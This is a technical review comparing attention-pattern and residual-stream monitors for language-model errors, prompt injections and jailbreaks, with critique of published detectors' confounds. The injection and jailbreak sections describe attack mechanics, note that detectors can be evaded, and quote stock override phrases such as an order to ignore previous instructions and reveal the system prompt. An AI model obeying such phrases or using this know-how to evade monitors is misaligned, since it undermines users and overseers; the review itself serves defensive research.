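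A trace is smaller in a long text, but it doesn't disappear. In the invented example, the "correct answer" feature raised one score by 3, which multiplies that token's weight by about 20 relative to each of the others. This raised the weight from 0.33 to 0.91 among three tokens, but would raise it only from 0.001 to 0.02 among 1,000 tokens with otherwise equal scores. A monitor that flags large weights would probably miss the second case, but one that compares the weights on the three options would still find the 20-fold difference if it is given their positions.

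## Detecting wrong answers from attention and from the residual stream

Researchers have tested attention-only monitors mostly on wrong answers, which many papers call hallucinations. With a trained classifier, these monitors usually reach an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.9. It is less clear whether residual-stream probes do better. One comparison on the same data found no difference, and another found that the probe did much better.

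### Reducing a pattern to a few numbers

A head's attention pattern grows with the length of the text, but a simple classifier needs a fixed number of inputs, so detectors reduce each pattern to a few numbers. Suppose a text has $T$ tokens, of which the first $P$ are the prompt and the rest are the answer.

The monitor that Chuang and colleagues built uses the lookback ratio. At answer token $i$, with average attention $C_i$ on the prompt and $G_i$ on the answer so far, this is

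$$r_i=\frac{C_i}{C_i+G_i},\qquad C_i=\frac1P\sum_{j\le P}a_{ij},\qquad G_i=\frac1{i-P}\sum_{j=P+1}^{i}a_{ij}.$$

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* uses $G_i$ as the numerator instead, which gives $1-r_i$. A trained classifier does equally well with either version, but anyone using an untrained monitor has to know in advance whether high or low values indicate a wrong answer.

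The sink score of a token is the average weight it receives from itself and all later tokens:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T}a_{ui}.$$

A detector called SinkProbe takes the $k$ largest sink scores in each head, whichever tokens they belong to, and feeds them to a logistic regression.

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat the tokens as points in a network and the attention weights as links between them. Their detector, LapEigvals, uses the eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian, which is a diagonal table of sink scores minus the table of attention weights. Eigenvalues normally take a lot of computation. But no token attends to later ones, so every entry above the diagonal is zero, and the eigenvalues of such a table are just its diagonal entries:

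$$\lambda_i=s_i-a_{ii}.$$

LapEigvals therefore measures how much a token attracts later attention, minus how much it attends to itself.

HeadEntropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention:

$$e_i=1-\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^2.$$

This measure is 0 if all the weight is on one token, and $1-1/n$ if the weight is spread evenly over $n$ tokens. An older measure, the attention score from LLM-Check, averages the logarithm of $a_{ii}$ over all tokens.

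For an invented example, take two prompt tokens and two answer tokens, and a head with the pattern

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0.6&0.4&0&0\\0.5&0.3&0.2&0\\0.5&0.1&0.3&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio at token 4 | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) | 0.60 |
| Sink score of token 1 | (1 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 | 0.65 |
| Laplacian eigenvalue of token 1 | 0.65 − 1 | −0.35 |
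| Laplacian eigenvalue of token 3 | (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 − 0.2 | 0.05 |
| HeadEntropy at token 4 | 1 − (0.25 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.01) | 0.64 |
| Attention score | average logarithm of 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 | −1.21 |

The first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue is never above zero, even when it is the strongest sink in the text. SinkProbe usually ranks that token first, but LapEigvals ranks it below any token that gets more attention from later tokens than from itself.

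The features also differ in how easily a server could collect them. HeadEntropy needs one more running total per row, of $e^{2s_{ij}}$ (where $s_{ij}$ is the attention score before the softmax), so it would fit into FlashAttention's single pass. A token's sink score adds up weights from many rows, and no weight is final until its row is complete, so computing it requires a second pass over the scores.

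### What attention alone achieves

Binkowski and colleagues had three small models answer questions from six datasets. GPT-4o mini compared each answer with the reference and labelled it right or wrong. The researchers discarded refusals. They took the largest eigenvalues from every head, usually 100 per head, compressed them to 512 numbers, and trained a logistic regression on those numbers to predict the labels. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B.

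| Dataset | Attention score, summed over heads | Same score per head, trained | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.532 | 0.842 | 0.889 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.589 | 0.827 | 0.874 |
| CoQA | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.830 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.541 | 0.814 | 0.829 |
| NQ-Open | 0.556 | 0.793 | 0.827 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.538 | 0.748 | 0.791 |

The score of 0.889 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with no source text, is good for a detector that isn't given the words of the answer. That score depends on using many layers. When answers were generated at a lower temperature (with less randomness), LapEigvals scored 0.872 on TriviaQA using all layers and 0.780 using the best single layer.

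The detector transfers to some other datasets but not all. After training on TriviaQA, it scored 0.818 on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, and 0.702 on CoQA, which asks questions in conversation. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it scored 0.522, hardly better than guessing. TruthfulQA is small and unbalanced, which may partly explain the low score.

SinkProbe did best among seven attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, but mostly by about 0.01. In the same tests, the lookback ratio scored 0.868 and LapEigvals 0.874 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. The detectors use very different formulas but probably pick up much of the same information. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals* argues that this shared information comes from attention sinks, but it supports this with an exact formula only for LapEigvals.

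Most of the information the classifier uses to detect wrong answers comes from a few sinks. When trained with a sparsity penalty, it kept only 1% to 4% of its inputs. On one set of school mathematics problems, it kept 38 out of 6,720. The strongest sink is nearly always in the prompt, but weaker ones are often in the answer, usually at spaces, punctuation and markers of the answer's format.

### The case for HeadEntropy

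Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, chose their feature because of an argument about training. If a head's score for token $j$ rises slightly, its weight $a_{ij}$ changes at the rate $a_{ij}(1-a_{ij})$. Adding up these rates over all tokens gives

$$\sum_j a_{ij}(1-a_{ij})=1-\sum_j a_{ij}^2=e_i,$$

so HeadEntropy measures how easily the pattern would move. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, raising one score by 0.1 changes its weight by 0.025. With weights of 0.98 and 0.02, raising the first score by the same amount changes its weight by only 0.002.

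Ostmeier and colleagues reason that training has settled the attention patterns behind well-learned associations, so a diffuse pattern would suggest that the answer has little support in the training data. They tested this on five published training checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-1B. For each step between checkpoints, they selected the 10% of 1,000 trivia questions on which the probability of the right answer had risen most. HeadEntropy fell on these questions relative to the middle 80%, but it didn't fall on the questions the model had got worse at.

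The effect was statistically clear but tiny, at 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument also has a gap, which they acknowledge. How far training moves a pattern depends on the size of the gradient that reaches the head, and they didn't measure that. A diffuse head also isn't always unsettled, since Li, Tai and colleagues found that the heads whose patterns vary least between texts tend to spread their attention widely. The feature could still work even if this explanation for it is wrong.

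### HeadEntropy against a residual-stream probe

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and three sizes of Qwen3. The models wrote their own answers to questions from three datasets. TriviaQA relies on memory, HotpotQA requires combining facts from supplied passages, and MedMCQA has multiple-choice medical questions. Two more datasets, FEVER (checking claims) and MATH, were used only for testing.

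HeadEntropy averages $e_i$ over the tokens of a section, such as the answer, to get one number per head. A logistic regression then uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is right. The residual-stream probe it is compared with is also a logistic regression, trained on the average vector of the final layer.

When trained and tested on the same dataset, HeadEntropy averaged 0.867, the probe 0.868, and the lookback ratio, which also used a trained classifier, 0.818. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, both attention features, HeadEntropy (0.879) and the lookback ratio (0.883), beat the probe (0.858).

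The figures vary too much between tests for the third decimal place to be meaningful. For that model and dataset, Ostmeier and colleagues report 0.879 for HeadEntropy in one table, and 0.93 and 0.94 in two others where they vary details of the method.

The published results for the residual-stream probe on a new dataset conflict. The main text gives 0.739 when the probe is trained on one dataset and tested on another, about the same as untrained HeadEntropy at 0.736. But it also gives the probe's loss from the change of dataset as 0.299, and subtracting that from 0.868 gives 0.569. The appendix gives 0.62.

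The 0.739 is most likely mislabelled and belongs to HeadEntropy's own trained classifier. The appendix gives 0.74 for that classifier, and the stated difference between it and the untrained version is also 0.2%. The loss of 0.299 and the appendix's 0.62 don't match exactly either, but both mean that the probe did much worse on new data. The table uses the appendix's figure wherever the appendix gives a separate one.

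| Detector | Same dataset | New dataset | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Final-layer residual-stream probe | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

If this reading is right, HeadEntropy beats the probe on new data, whereas in the abstract the two only match. Training the classifier also gives no benefit on new data, since averaging over all heads does as well as the transferred classifier.

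Despite that average, untrained HeadEntropy failed on Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.536, compared with 0.80 to 0.82 on the three Qwen3 models. The untrained lookback ratio is unreliable across datasets. It scored 0.719 on TriviaQA, where more attention to the prompt went with right answers, but 0.376 on MATH, where more attention to the prompt went with wrong answers. When solving a mathematics problem, a model may need to attend more to its own working than to the question.

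### A comparison that puts the probe far ahead

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found a much larger gap. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to fit on a cheap graphics card. Each of the four datasets had 400 items, about half true and half false. The models read supplied answers instead of writing their own, and the detectors used data from the last token.

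The residual-stream probes were linear classifiers, one per layer, and Aiersilan reports the result from the best layer. The attention detector, which needed no training, was the Shannon entropy of the last token's attention, $-\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$, averaged over the heads of a layer. For this detector, Aiersilan reports the best result from the first, middle and last layers.

One way to compare the two is to divide their advantages over guessing:

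$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{attention AUROC}-0.5}{\text{probe AUROC}-0.5}.$$

Aiersilan doesn't calculate this ratio, but it follows from the published scores. Each cell below gives the attention AUROC, the probe AUROC and, in bold, the ratio.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.603, 0.914, **0.25** | 0.581, 0.904, **0.20** | 0.489, 0.915, **−0.03** |
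| HaluEval-QA | 0.941, 0.998, **0.89** | 0.902, 0.998, **0.81** | 0.866, 0.997, **0.74** |
| FEVER | 0.686, 0.955, **0.41** | 0.580, 0.960, **0.17** | 0.609, 0.921, **0.26** |
| Simple facts | 0.639, 1.000, **0.28** | 0.774, 0.998, **0.55** | 0.683, 1.000, **0.37** |

For the trained detectors of Ostmeier and colleagues, the same ratio is 0.367 / 0.368, or almost exactly 1, whereas on TruthfulQA, attention got at most a quarter of the probe's advantage. The ratio can be negative or exceed 1, so it isn't a share of information.

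Some of the probe's scores are probably too high. The set of simple facts covers 30 capitals, 20 chemical symbols, 20 books and 8 planets, with one true and one false statement for each. That makes 156 statements, but the set has 400, so it must contain repeats or close variants. If some of these were split between the training and test data, the probe could score 1.000 partly because it was trained on the same or similar statements.

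Supplying the answers also changes what the probe has to detect. A model that reads "The capital of France is Berlin" may represent it as false, which the probe can detect, but a model that writes a wrong answer itself usually represents it as plausible. A probe that works on supplied answers may therefore miss errors the model writes itself, which are the ones a monitor usually needs to detect. This could partly explain why Aiersilan's probes scored 0.90 to 1.00 while the probe in the HeadEntropy tests averaged 0.868.

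### Wrong tool calls

In a third comparison, *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model*, Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on both attention and the residual stream. They studied models that call outside software, for example to transfer money, and counted a call as hallucinated if it didn't match the reference call.

The attention detectors average the heads in each layer to form one network of tokens, then calculate five numbers from it. The most important is the Fiedler value, which is low when the network is almost split into separate groups and zero when it is completely split. One version gives the five numbers from every layer to a classifier, usually a set of decision trees. The other first summarises how each number changes across the layers. The residual-stream probe is a small neural network that reads eight layers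 at the function's name, its arguments and the end of the call.

| Model | Residual-stream probe | Attention, layer by layer | Attention, summarised | Ratio, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 | 0.97 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 | 0.90 |
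| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 | 1.06 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 | 1.09 |

Noël and colleagues conclude that the best detector depends on the size of the model, and they recommend a different one for each size range. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Each test set had only about 110 to 150 calls, and the 95% confidence intervals of the probe and the layer-by-layer detector overlap for all seven models, so roughly equal performance would fit the data just as well.

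Their explanation for the detector's score of 0.432 on Phi-4 Mini is also unconvincing. They attribute the score to several of the model's heads sharing keys, but heads in the Llama models share keys too, and the same detector scored at least 0.856 on those models.

In a second, smaller experiment on the Llama models, the probe outscored the layer-by-layer attention detector on all three sizes, with 0.886, 0.919 and 0.916 against 0.570, 0.665 and 0.839. But this experiment limited both methods to eight layers. The probe had already been using eight, so the limit removed layers only from the attention detector.

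At least one of the detector's five numbers measures how a "signal" varies over the network, but Noël and colleagues don't define that signal. If it comes from the residual stream, the detector doesn't use attention alone.

They also tried a weighted average of the attention score and the probe's score, choosing the weights on separate data. This raised the AUROC by 0.004 for one model and didn't raise it for the other six. If the two inputs revealed different mistakes, combining them should have helped more. Overlap is expected because attention heads compute their patterns from the residual stream.

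### Training explains much of the gap

A plain average over heads can hide a signal that a trained classifier would find. Suppose head A has an entropy of 0.8 on wrong answers and 0.4 on right ones, and head B has 0.3 on wrong answers and 0.7 on right ones. The average is 0.55 for both right and wrong answers, so a detector that uses it can do no better than guessing. A logistic regression can give head A a positive weight and head B a negative one, which separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

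Real models behave much like this. In tests by Binkowski and colleagues, the attention score rose from 0.532 to 0.842 on TriviaQA and from 0.541 to 0.814 on TruthfulQA when a classifier received the heads separately. HeadEntropy shows a similar improvement on Llama-3.1-8B, where the untrained score averaged 0.536 over five datasets and the trained scores were 0.879, 0.858 and 0.739 on three of them.

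Aiersilan also tested Llama-3.1-8B. The 0.603 score there on TruthfulQA is about what one would expect from an untrained average over heads on this model, and it is a poor guide to what a trained attention-only monitor would score. LapEigvals scored 0.829 on TruthfulQA with the same model. That test used answers the model had written, so the score isn't directly comparable with the probe's 0.914, but it suggests that a trained attention-only monitor would close most of the apparent gap between 0.603 and 0.914.

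Using a classifier at all matters much more than its size. Aiersilan also trained neural networks with two hidden layers on the residual stream, and their AUROC was within 0.01 of the linear probe's in every case. Ostmeier and colleagues tried a neural network and boosted decision trees on HeadEntropy, and neither was consistently better than logistic regression.

### Layers, and where the evidence is

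HeadEntropy uses every layer, while the residual-stream method it tied with uses only the last one. Aiersilan's probes did best in the middle layers of Llama and Mistral (layers 13 to 18 of 32 on the natural-language datasets) and somewhat later in Qwen. This suggests that Ostmeier and colleagues chose a poor layer for the residual stream, so the tie may understate what the residual stream contains.

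Using the last layer may be only a small handicap for the probe. Aiersilan describes a slight decline in performance towards the last layer, and estimates that a probe on one fixed middle layer for each model would score at most 0.02 below one on the best layer for each dataset. But those estimates are for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The last layer mostly serves to predict the next token, so a probe trained there may depend more on the wording of a particular dataset. That would fit the probe's large drop in performance on new data, but none of these studies compared a middle-layer probe with attention under the same change of dataset.

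Another possible explanation for the pattern in Aiersilan's results is that attention is most useful for detecting wrong answers when the evidence is in the prompt. Of the four datasets in those results, only HaluEval-QA supplies a passage with each question, and it has by far the highest ratios. Lookback ratios rely on the same idea, since a model that doesn't use the document in its answer should show low attention to it.

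The other results don't support this as a general rule. Trained HeadEntropy scored 0.877 to 0.908 on TriviaQA, which has no passages, and 0.828 to 0.874 on HotpotQA, which has them. Even the lookback ratio reached 0.883 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, although the prompt contained no document to look back at. Attention can therefore show some sign that a model has failed to recall a fact. For example, certain heads in Gemma 2 2B attend less to a name that the model doesn't recognise.

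### The first layer's surprising success

The 0.941 on HaluEval-QA comes from the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A first-layer head computes its queries and keys before any other head or MLP layer has added to the residual stream. Its query at the last token therefore depends only on that token and its position, and can't reflect whether the passage supports the answer as a whole. This counts against Aiersilan's suggested explanation that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer.

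A first-layer head can respond only to surface features of the text. Its attention may become more diffuse because a longer answer has more tokens. If the right answer ends with a word from the passage and the false one doesn't, the head may attend to the earlier copy of that word. The last token may be a full stop in one group of answers and a word in the other, which would give the head a very different query.

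HaluEval-QA's false answers come from a language model, so they probably differ systematically from the true ones in length or style. A few lines of code could check for these differences without running the model. The residual-stream probe's score of 0.998 on the same data may also reflect these differences rather than whether the answers are true, which makes the ratio of 0.89 doubtful too.

### Length in the other comparisons

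Length could also have helped the detectors in the HeadEntropy tests. Ostmeier and colleagues stopped each response after 768 tokens and removed the unfinished ones from the training data, but not from the test data. A response that stops before giving an answer counts as wrong. The two smaller Qwen3 models averaged more than 500 tokens of written reasoning on MedMCQA, so many of their responses may have reached the limit. A detector could have flagged those responses as wrong from their length alone.

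The scores fit this suspicion. On MedMCQA, trained HeadEntropy scored 0.86 to 0.91 on the Qwen3 models, which reason before they answer, and 0.739 on Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't. Untrained HeadEntropy also did best on Qwen3 and worst on Llama. Other differences between the models could produce the same result, and untrained HeadEntropy scored in between on Gemma, which also reasons first.

HeadEntropy's score of 0.858 on HotpotQA could also partly reflect whether Llama had followed the instructions. The prompt asked for an answer of one to five words, but Llama's answers averaged 48 tokens. Marking required an exact match with a short reference, so a long answer would generally count as wrong even if it contained the right name.

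The features depend on text length in different ways. The largest possible value of $e_i$ is $1-1/n$, which is 0.96 with 26 tokens and 0.997 with 300. If a detector uses the 100 largest sink scores, the 100th is the smallest score in a text of 100 tokens but one of the larger scores in a text of 1,000. A classifier that can draw on over a thousand heads can probably estimate the length quite accurately.

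For tool calls, the cue to a wrong answer is the output's format. Noël and colleagues labelled an output as hallucinated if the reference contained a call but they couldn't parse the output as one, for example because the model had replied in ordinary prose. That is a real failure, but a parser would detect it without access to attention. They did keep reference calls from appearing in both the training and test data, which stops a classifier from relying on memorised calls.

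### Why a text-only baseline is needed

A text-only baseline is a classifier that gets the question and answer, or just their length and punctuation, but nothing from inside the model. It has to use the same labels and data split as the monitor. The monitor's margin over this baseline is better evidence about the model's internals than the monitor's own AUROC.

If right and wrong answers differ in length, a detector can score well without being able to tell when a model is wrong. Suppose every right answer in a test set is a three-word phrase and every wrong one is a full sentence. Counting words then gives an AUROC of 1.0. Any attention feature that grows with length will also score 1.0, and so will a residual-stream probe, so the ratio of their scores will be 1.

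Volodichev and colleagues did include such a baseline. Before they filtered their data, it scored 0.84, which is higher than most of LapEigvals' scores in the table above. This shows how large the problem can be, but because the data were different, it doesn't show how much of LapEigvals' scores the problem explains.

None of the nine baselines that Ostmeier and colleagues used classifies the text or measures length. The closest is the model's stated certainty, which scored 0.655 on average. Noël and colleagues compare their detectors with token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples, which don't test for cues in the format either.

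A small classifier with little factual knowledge is a better baseline for finding shortcuts in the data than a large language model, which may have enough knowledge to identify a wrong answer. Outperforming the large model is a different and harder test. The classifier should also be tested on the questions alone, because some topics are harder than others, and a monitor can score well by detecting hard questions without detecting anything about a particular answer.

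A stronger check would compare right and wrong answers of equal length to the same question, all written by the model under test, so that topic, length and authorship are the same in both groups. It would then score a trained attention-only monitor and a residual-stream probe with a free choice of layers on those pairs. The difference between their scores would be much better evidence about the two inputs than the scores of 0.867 and 0.868, or 0.603 and 0.914.

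## Jailbreaks and injected instructions

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model is processing, such as a web page or an email, so that the model carries them out instead of its assigned task. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get round the model's refusals. A particular piece of text sets off both failures, so it seems natural to look for them in attention patterns. For injections, the argument goes like this:

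1. To carry out an instruction, a model has to use information from the instruction's tokens when it writes its reply.
2. In an ordinary transformer, only attention moves information between tokens.
3. So if a model obeys an injected instruction, some heads must have drawn on it, and their weights record this.

Information from an injected instruction can reach the last token through intermediate tokens, so the last token doesn't have to attend to the instruction itself. More importantly, attention to the instruction doesn't show that the model followed it, because the model also has to read an instruction to refuse it, translate it or warn the user about it.

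In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) asked Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, to summarise meeting notes that contained an order to ignore all previous instructions and reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The model replied that it couldn't reveal system prompts but could summarise the meeting. It must have read the order to write that reply, even though it didn't obey it.

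### How Attention Tracker works

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known attention-only monitor for injections in *Attention Tracker*. They examined attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. On ordinary inputs, certain heads at that token attend strongly to the original instruction. When the data contains an injection, these heads attend less to the original instruction and more to the injected one. They call this shift the distraction effect.

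To find these heads, they gave the model the instruction to say a random word, followed by one of 30 random sentences. They then repeated this with "Ignore previous instruction and say ..." added to each sentence. For each head, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total attention on the original instruction, and kept the head if

$$(\mu_\text{normal}-4\sigma_\text{normal})-(\mu_\text{attack}+4\sigma_\text{attack})>0.$$

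Suppose a head's attention on the instruction averages 0.60 normally and 0.20 under attack, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The result is (0.60 − 4 × 0.03) − (0.20 + 4 × 0.04) = 0.12, so the head qualifies. If the first standard deviation were 0.08, the result would be −0.08 and the head would not qualify, even though its average attention would fall by the same amount.

On Llama-3-8B, the rule keeps three of the 1,024 heads. The monitor averages their attention to the original instruction and flags an input if this "focus score" is low. On the deepset injection set, these three heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads.

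The table gives the range of AUROCs over five small models. The two trained classifiers take only the text as input, so each has one score per dataset.

| Detector | Open-Prompt-Injection | deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Protect AI's text classifier | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Meta's text classifier, Prompt-Guard | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether the text is safe | 0.52–0.75 | 0.49–0.92 |
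| Checking whether the model can still repeat a secret key | 0.27–0.99 | 0.45–0.70 |

None of the baselines reads the residual stream, so these results don't show whether a probe would do better.

Hung and colleagues describe their method as training-free, but Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* that it still needs labelled examples to choose the heads. Kawasaki and Lee also found that the published code divides the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the data, which makes the score much like a lookback ratio.

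### Longer texts and agents

Injections matter most for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on agent benchmarks with the same five models, again choosing heads on the same kind of artificial sentences. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on deepset, 0.89 on attacks against an email assistant and 0.72 on InjecAgent, which covers a range of tools. On AgentDojo, where the injection is inside long tool outputs such as banking data, it was 0.57, though this figure is rough because the sample had only 51 cases.

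The failure occurs partly because the distraction effect doesn't always go in the expected direction. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads attended more to the user's instruction when AgentDojo data contained an attack. Attention Tracker discards such heads. Kawasaki and Lee instead built a classifier, AttnDA, that gives every head its own positive or negative weight. After training on AgentDojo, it scored 0.94 on held-out cases, compared with 0.62 for Attention Tracker with heads chosen on the same data. When trained on any other dataset, AttnDA scored at most 0.65 on AgentDojo. The attention patterns on AgentDojo contain a signal, but a developer needs examples from similar tasks to find it.

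Length is another likely reason. Hung and colleagues reported that longer data hardly lowered the focus score on Llama-3-8B. But in the tests reported in *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Attention Tracker was in effect sorting texts by length. It flagged 98% to 99% of harmless long documents and almost no harmless short ones. With the same threshold, it caught every attack in the long documents and missed 53% to 100% of those in the short ones.

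### Comparisons with residual-stream probes

Zou and colleagues' own detector, PIShield, is a logistic-regression probe on the residual-stream vector at the text's last token, taken from the layer that works best on validation data. On average across their benchmarks, PIShield wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts and missed 1.4% of attacks, while Attention Tracker wrongly flagged 32.8% and missed 55.3%.

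The gap is very large, but PIShield was trained on 20,000 texts of up to 10,000 words, half of them with injected instructions, while Attention Tracker's heads were chosen using 30 sentences. A fixed threshold also penalises any score that changes with text length. PIShield looks for any instruction in the data, so it may raise false alarms when some are legitimate, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge.

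Kawasaki and Lee compared attention with a logistic regression on the last layer's residual-stream vectors. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four datasets and five models.

| Detector | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| AttnDA | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Last-layer residual-stream probe | 0.94 | 0.58 |

The probe is slightly ahead on familiar data and far behind on new data, much as Ostmeier and colleagues found for wrong answers. Both studies used the last layer, so the same objection applies. Zou and colleagues found that another layer was better for detecting injections, and their probe worked well on benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. The drop to 0.58 may therefore come from the choice of layer and the narrow training data rather than a lack of information in the residual stream.

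Probes can also score well for the wrong reason. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) warns that a probe may respond to the conversation around an injection. It cites a test on a web agent in which metadata alone gave an AUROC of 1.000.

### Attending and obeying

Gupta and Tembey made the most informative comparison, because they separated attacks the model obeyed from those it resisted. They ran 2,000 injections on each of two models, and a language model judged whether each reply had complied. Each AUROC in the table compares attacks with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The "exposure probe" is a residual-stream probe trained on agent transcripts to detect injections in the latest tool output.

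| Detector | Model | All attacks | Obeyed | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker | Gemma 4 26B | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield | Gemma 4 26B | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Exposure probe | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 |
| Exposure probe | Gemma 4 26B | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

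Neither kind of input is better across all attacks, but Attention Tracker is the best of the three at detecting attacks that worked. This was true on Qwen3.6 even though only 10 of that model's 40 layers have softmax patterns. Gupta and Tembey suggest that Attention Tracker measures how much the injected text is influencing the reply. They think PIShield recognises obvious injections, which are also the easiest for a model to refuse. The exposure probe complicates this explanation because, like PIShield, it was trained on labels that recorded only whether an injection was present, yet, like Attention Tracker, it did better on the attacks that the model obeyed.

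The obeyed and resisted attacks also differed in wording. To get more attacks that succeeded, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed ones with versions that ended with an instruction to treat the injected text as the controlling request. That instruction could attract attention whether or not the model obeys. These versions made up 41% of the obeyed attacks on Gemma and 7% on Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage on obeyed attacks was about 0.25 on both models, so the added instruction probably isn't the main cause.

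Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *BASIS* by training a separate logistic regression for each of the two questions. One predicts whether an injection is present, and the other, trained only on attacks, predicts whether the model will obey it. The paper calls these classifiers "attention probes", but they use the model's own attention patterns as input, specifically the share of each head's attention that falls on the original instruction rather than the data. Both make their predictions before the model writes anything.

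Across six models and four tasks, the classifier trained to detect injections did so with an AUROC of 1.000. When Qin, Zhu and colleagues used its score to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the classifier trained on whether the model obeyed. Attention patterns therefore contained information about both the presence of an injection and its success, but a monitor trained only to detect injections was a poor guide to which ones would succeed.

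The two classifiers also relied on different heads. On Qwen3-8B, the first needed only about 10 heads, most of which attended less to the original instruction when an injection was present. The second used 100 to 300, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative weights. A positive weight means that more attention to the original instruction counts as evidence that the model will obey the injected one. Checking only which instruction gets more attention would miss this.

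Confusing the two questions can lead a defense to withhold answers that the model could have given users safely. Qin, Zhu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B classify the sentiment of texts under six versions of the instruction, with 500 attacks on each. The model resisted between 235 and 500 of the attacks on each version, but Attention Tracker rejected every attack the model resisted. A system that rejected an input only when both classifiers flagged it blocked at most 12.4% of the resisted attacks, and at most 3.8% of all attacks got past it and succeeded.

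The 0.953 may partly reflect the kinds of attack in the test. If some kinds succeed more often than others, a classifier can predict success by recognising the kind. Qin, Zhu and colleagues also didn't train a residual-stream probe on the same labels for comparison. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B in which residual-stream probes trained on attack success scored 0.825 to 0.891, but the attacks were different, so this isn't evidence that attention predicts success better. In the same study, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action in 47% of 634 turns where a probe had flagged an injection.

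Attackers who know how a detector works can also optimise their text to evade it, so its scores on ordinary attacks may overstate the protection it gives.

### Jailbreaks and attention to the harmful request

With an injection, the application's developer usually knows where the intended instruction ends and the data begins. A jailbreak has no such boundary, since the harmful request and the text that disguises it both come from the user. Jailbreaks also seem to work by drawing attention away from the harmful part of the prompt, whereas an injected instruction works by attracting attention.

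Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, divided a head's attention on the harmful request inside a jailbreak by its attention on the same request alone. A head that gives the request 0.50 alone and 0.15 inside the jailbreak has an "attention rate" of 0.3. They first studied an attack that adds a 60-token suffix to a request and changes its tokens step by step until the model complies. On Gemma 2 9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so the fall wasn't simply a result of adding text.

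For two other kinds of jailbreak, Hu and colleagues replaced part of the disguising text in finished prompts with the letter "x". When they replaced less of it, the attack succeeded more often and the attention rate was lower. But almost any meaningful text would probably receive more attention than a row of x's, so a low attention rate doesn't necessarily indicate a jailbreak.

They also found that sharpening the attention weights on the prompt made jailbreaks less successful. This is weak evidence that lost attention causes the model to comply, because they note that sharpening could help in two ways. It could return attention to the harmful request, which triggers a refusal, or concentrate attention on the disguise, so that the model doesn't detect the request. The attention rate also can't be used to monitor for jailbreaks unless someone first marks the harmful request.

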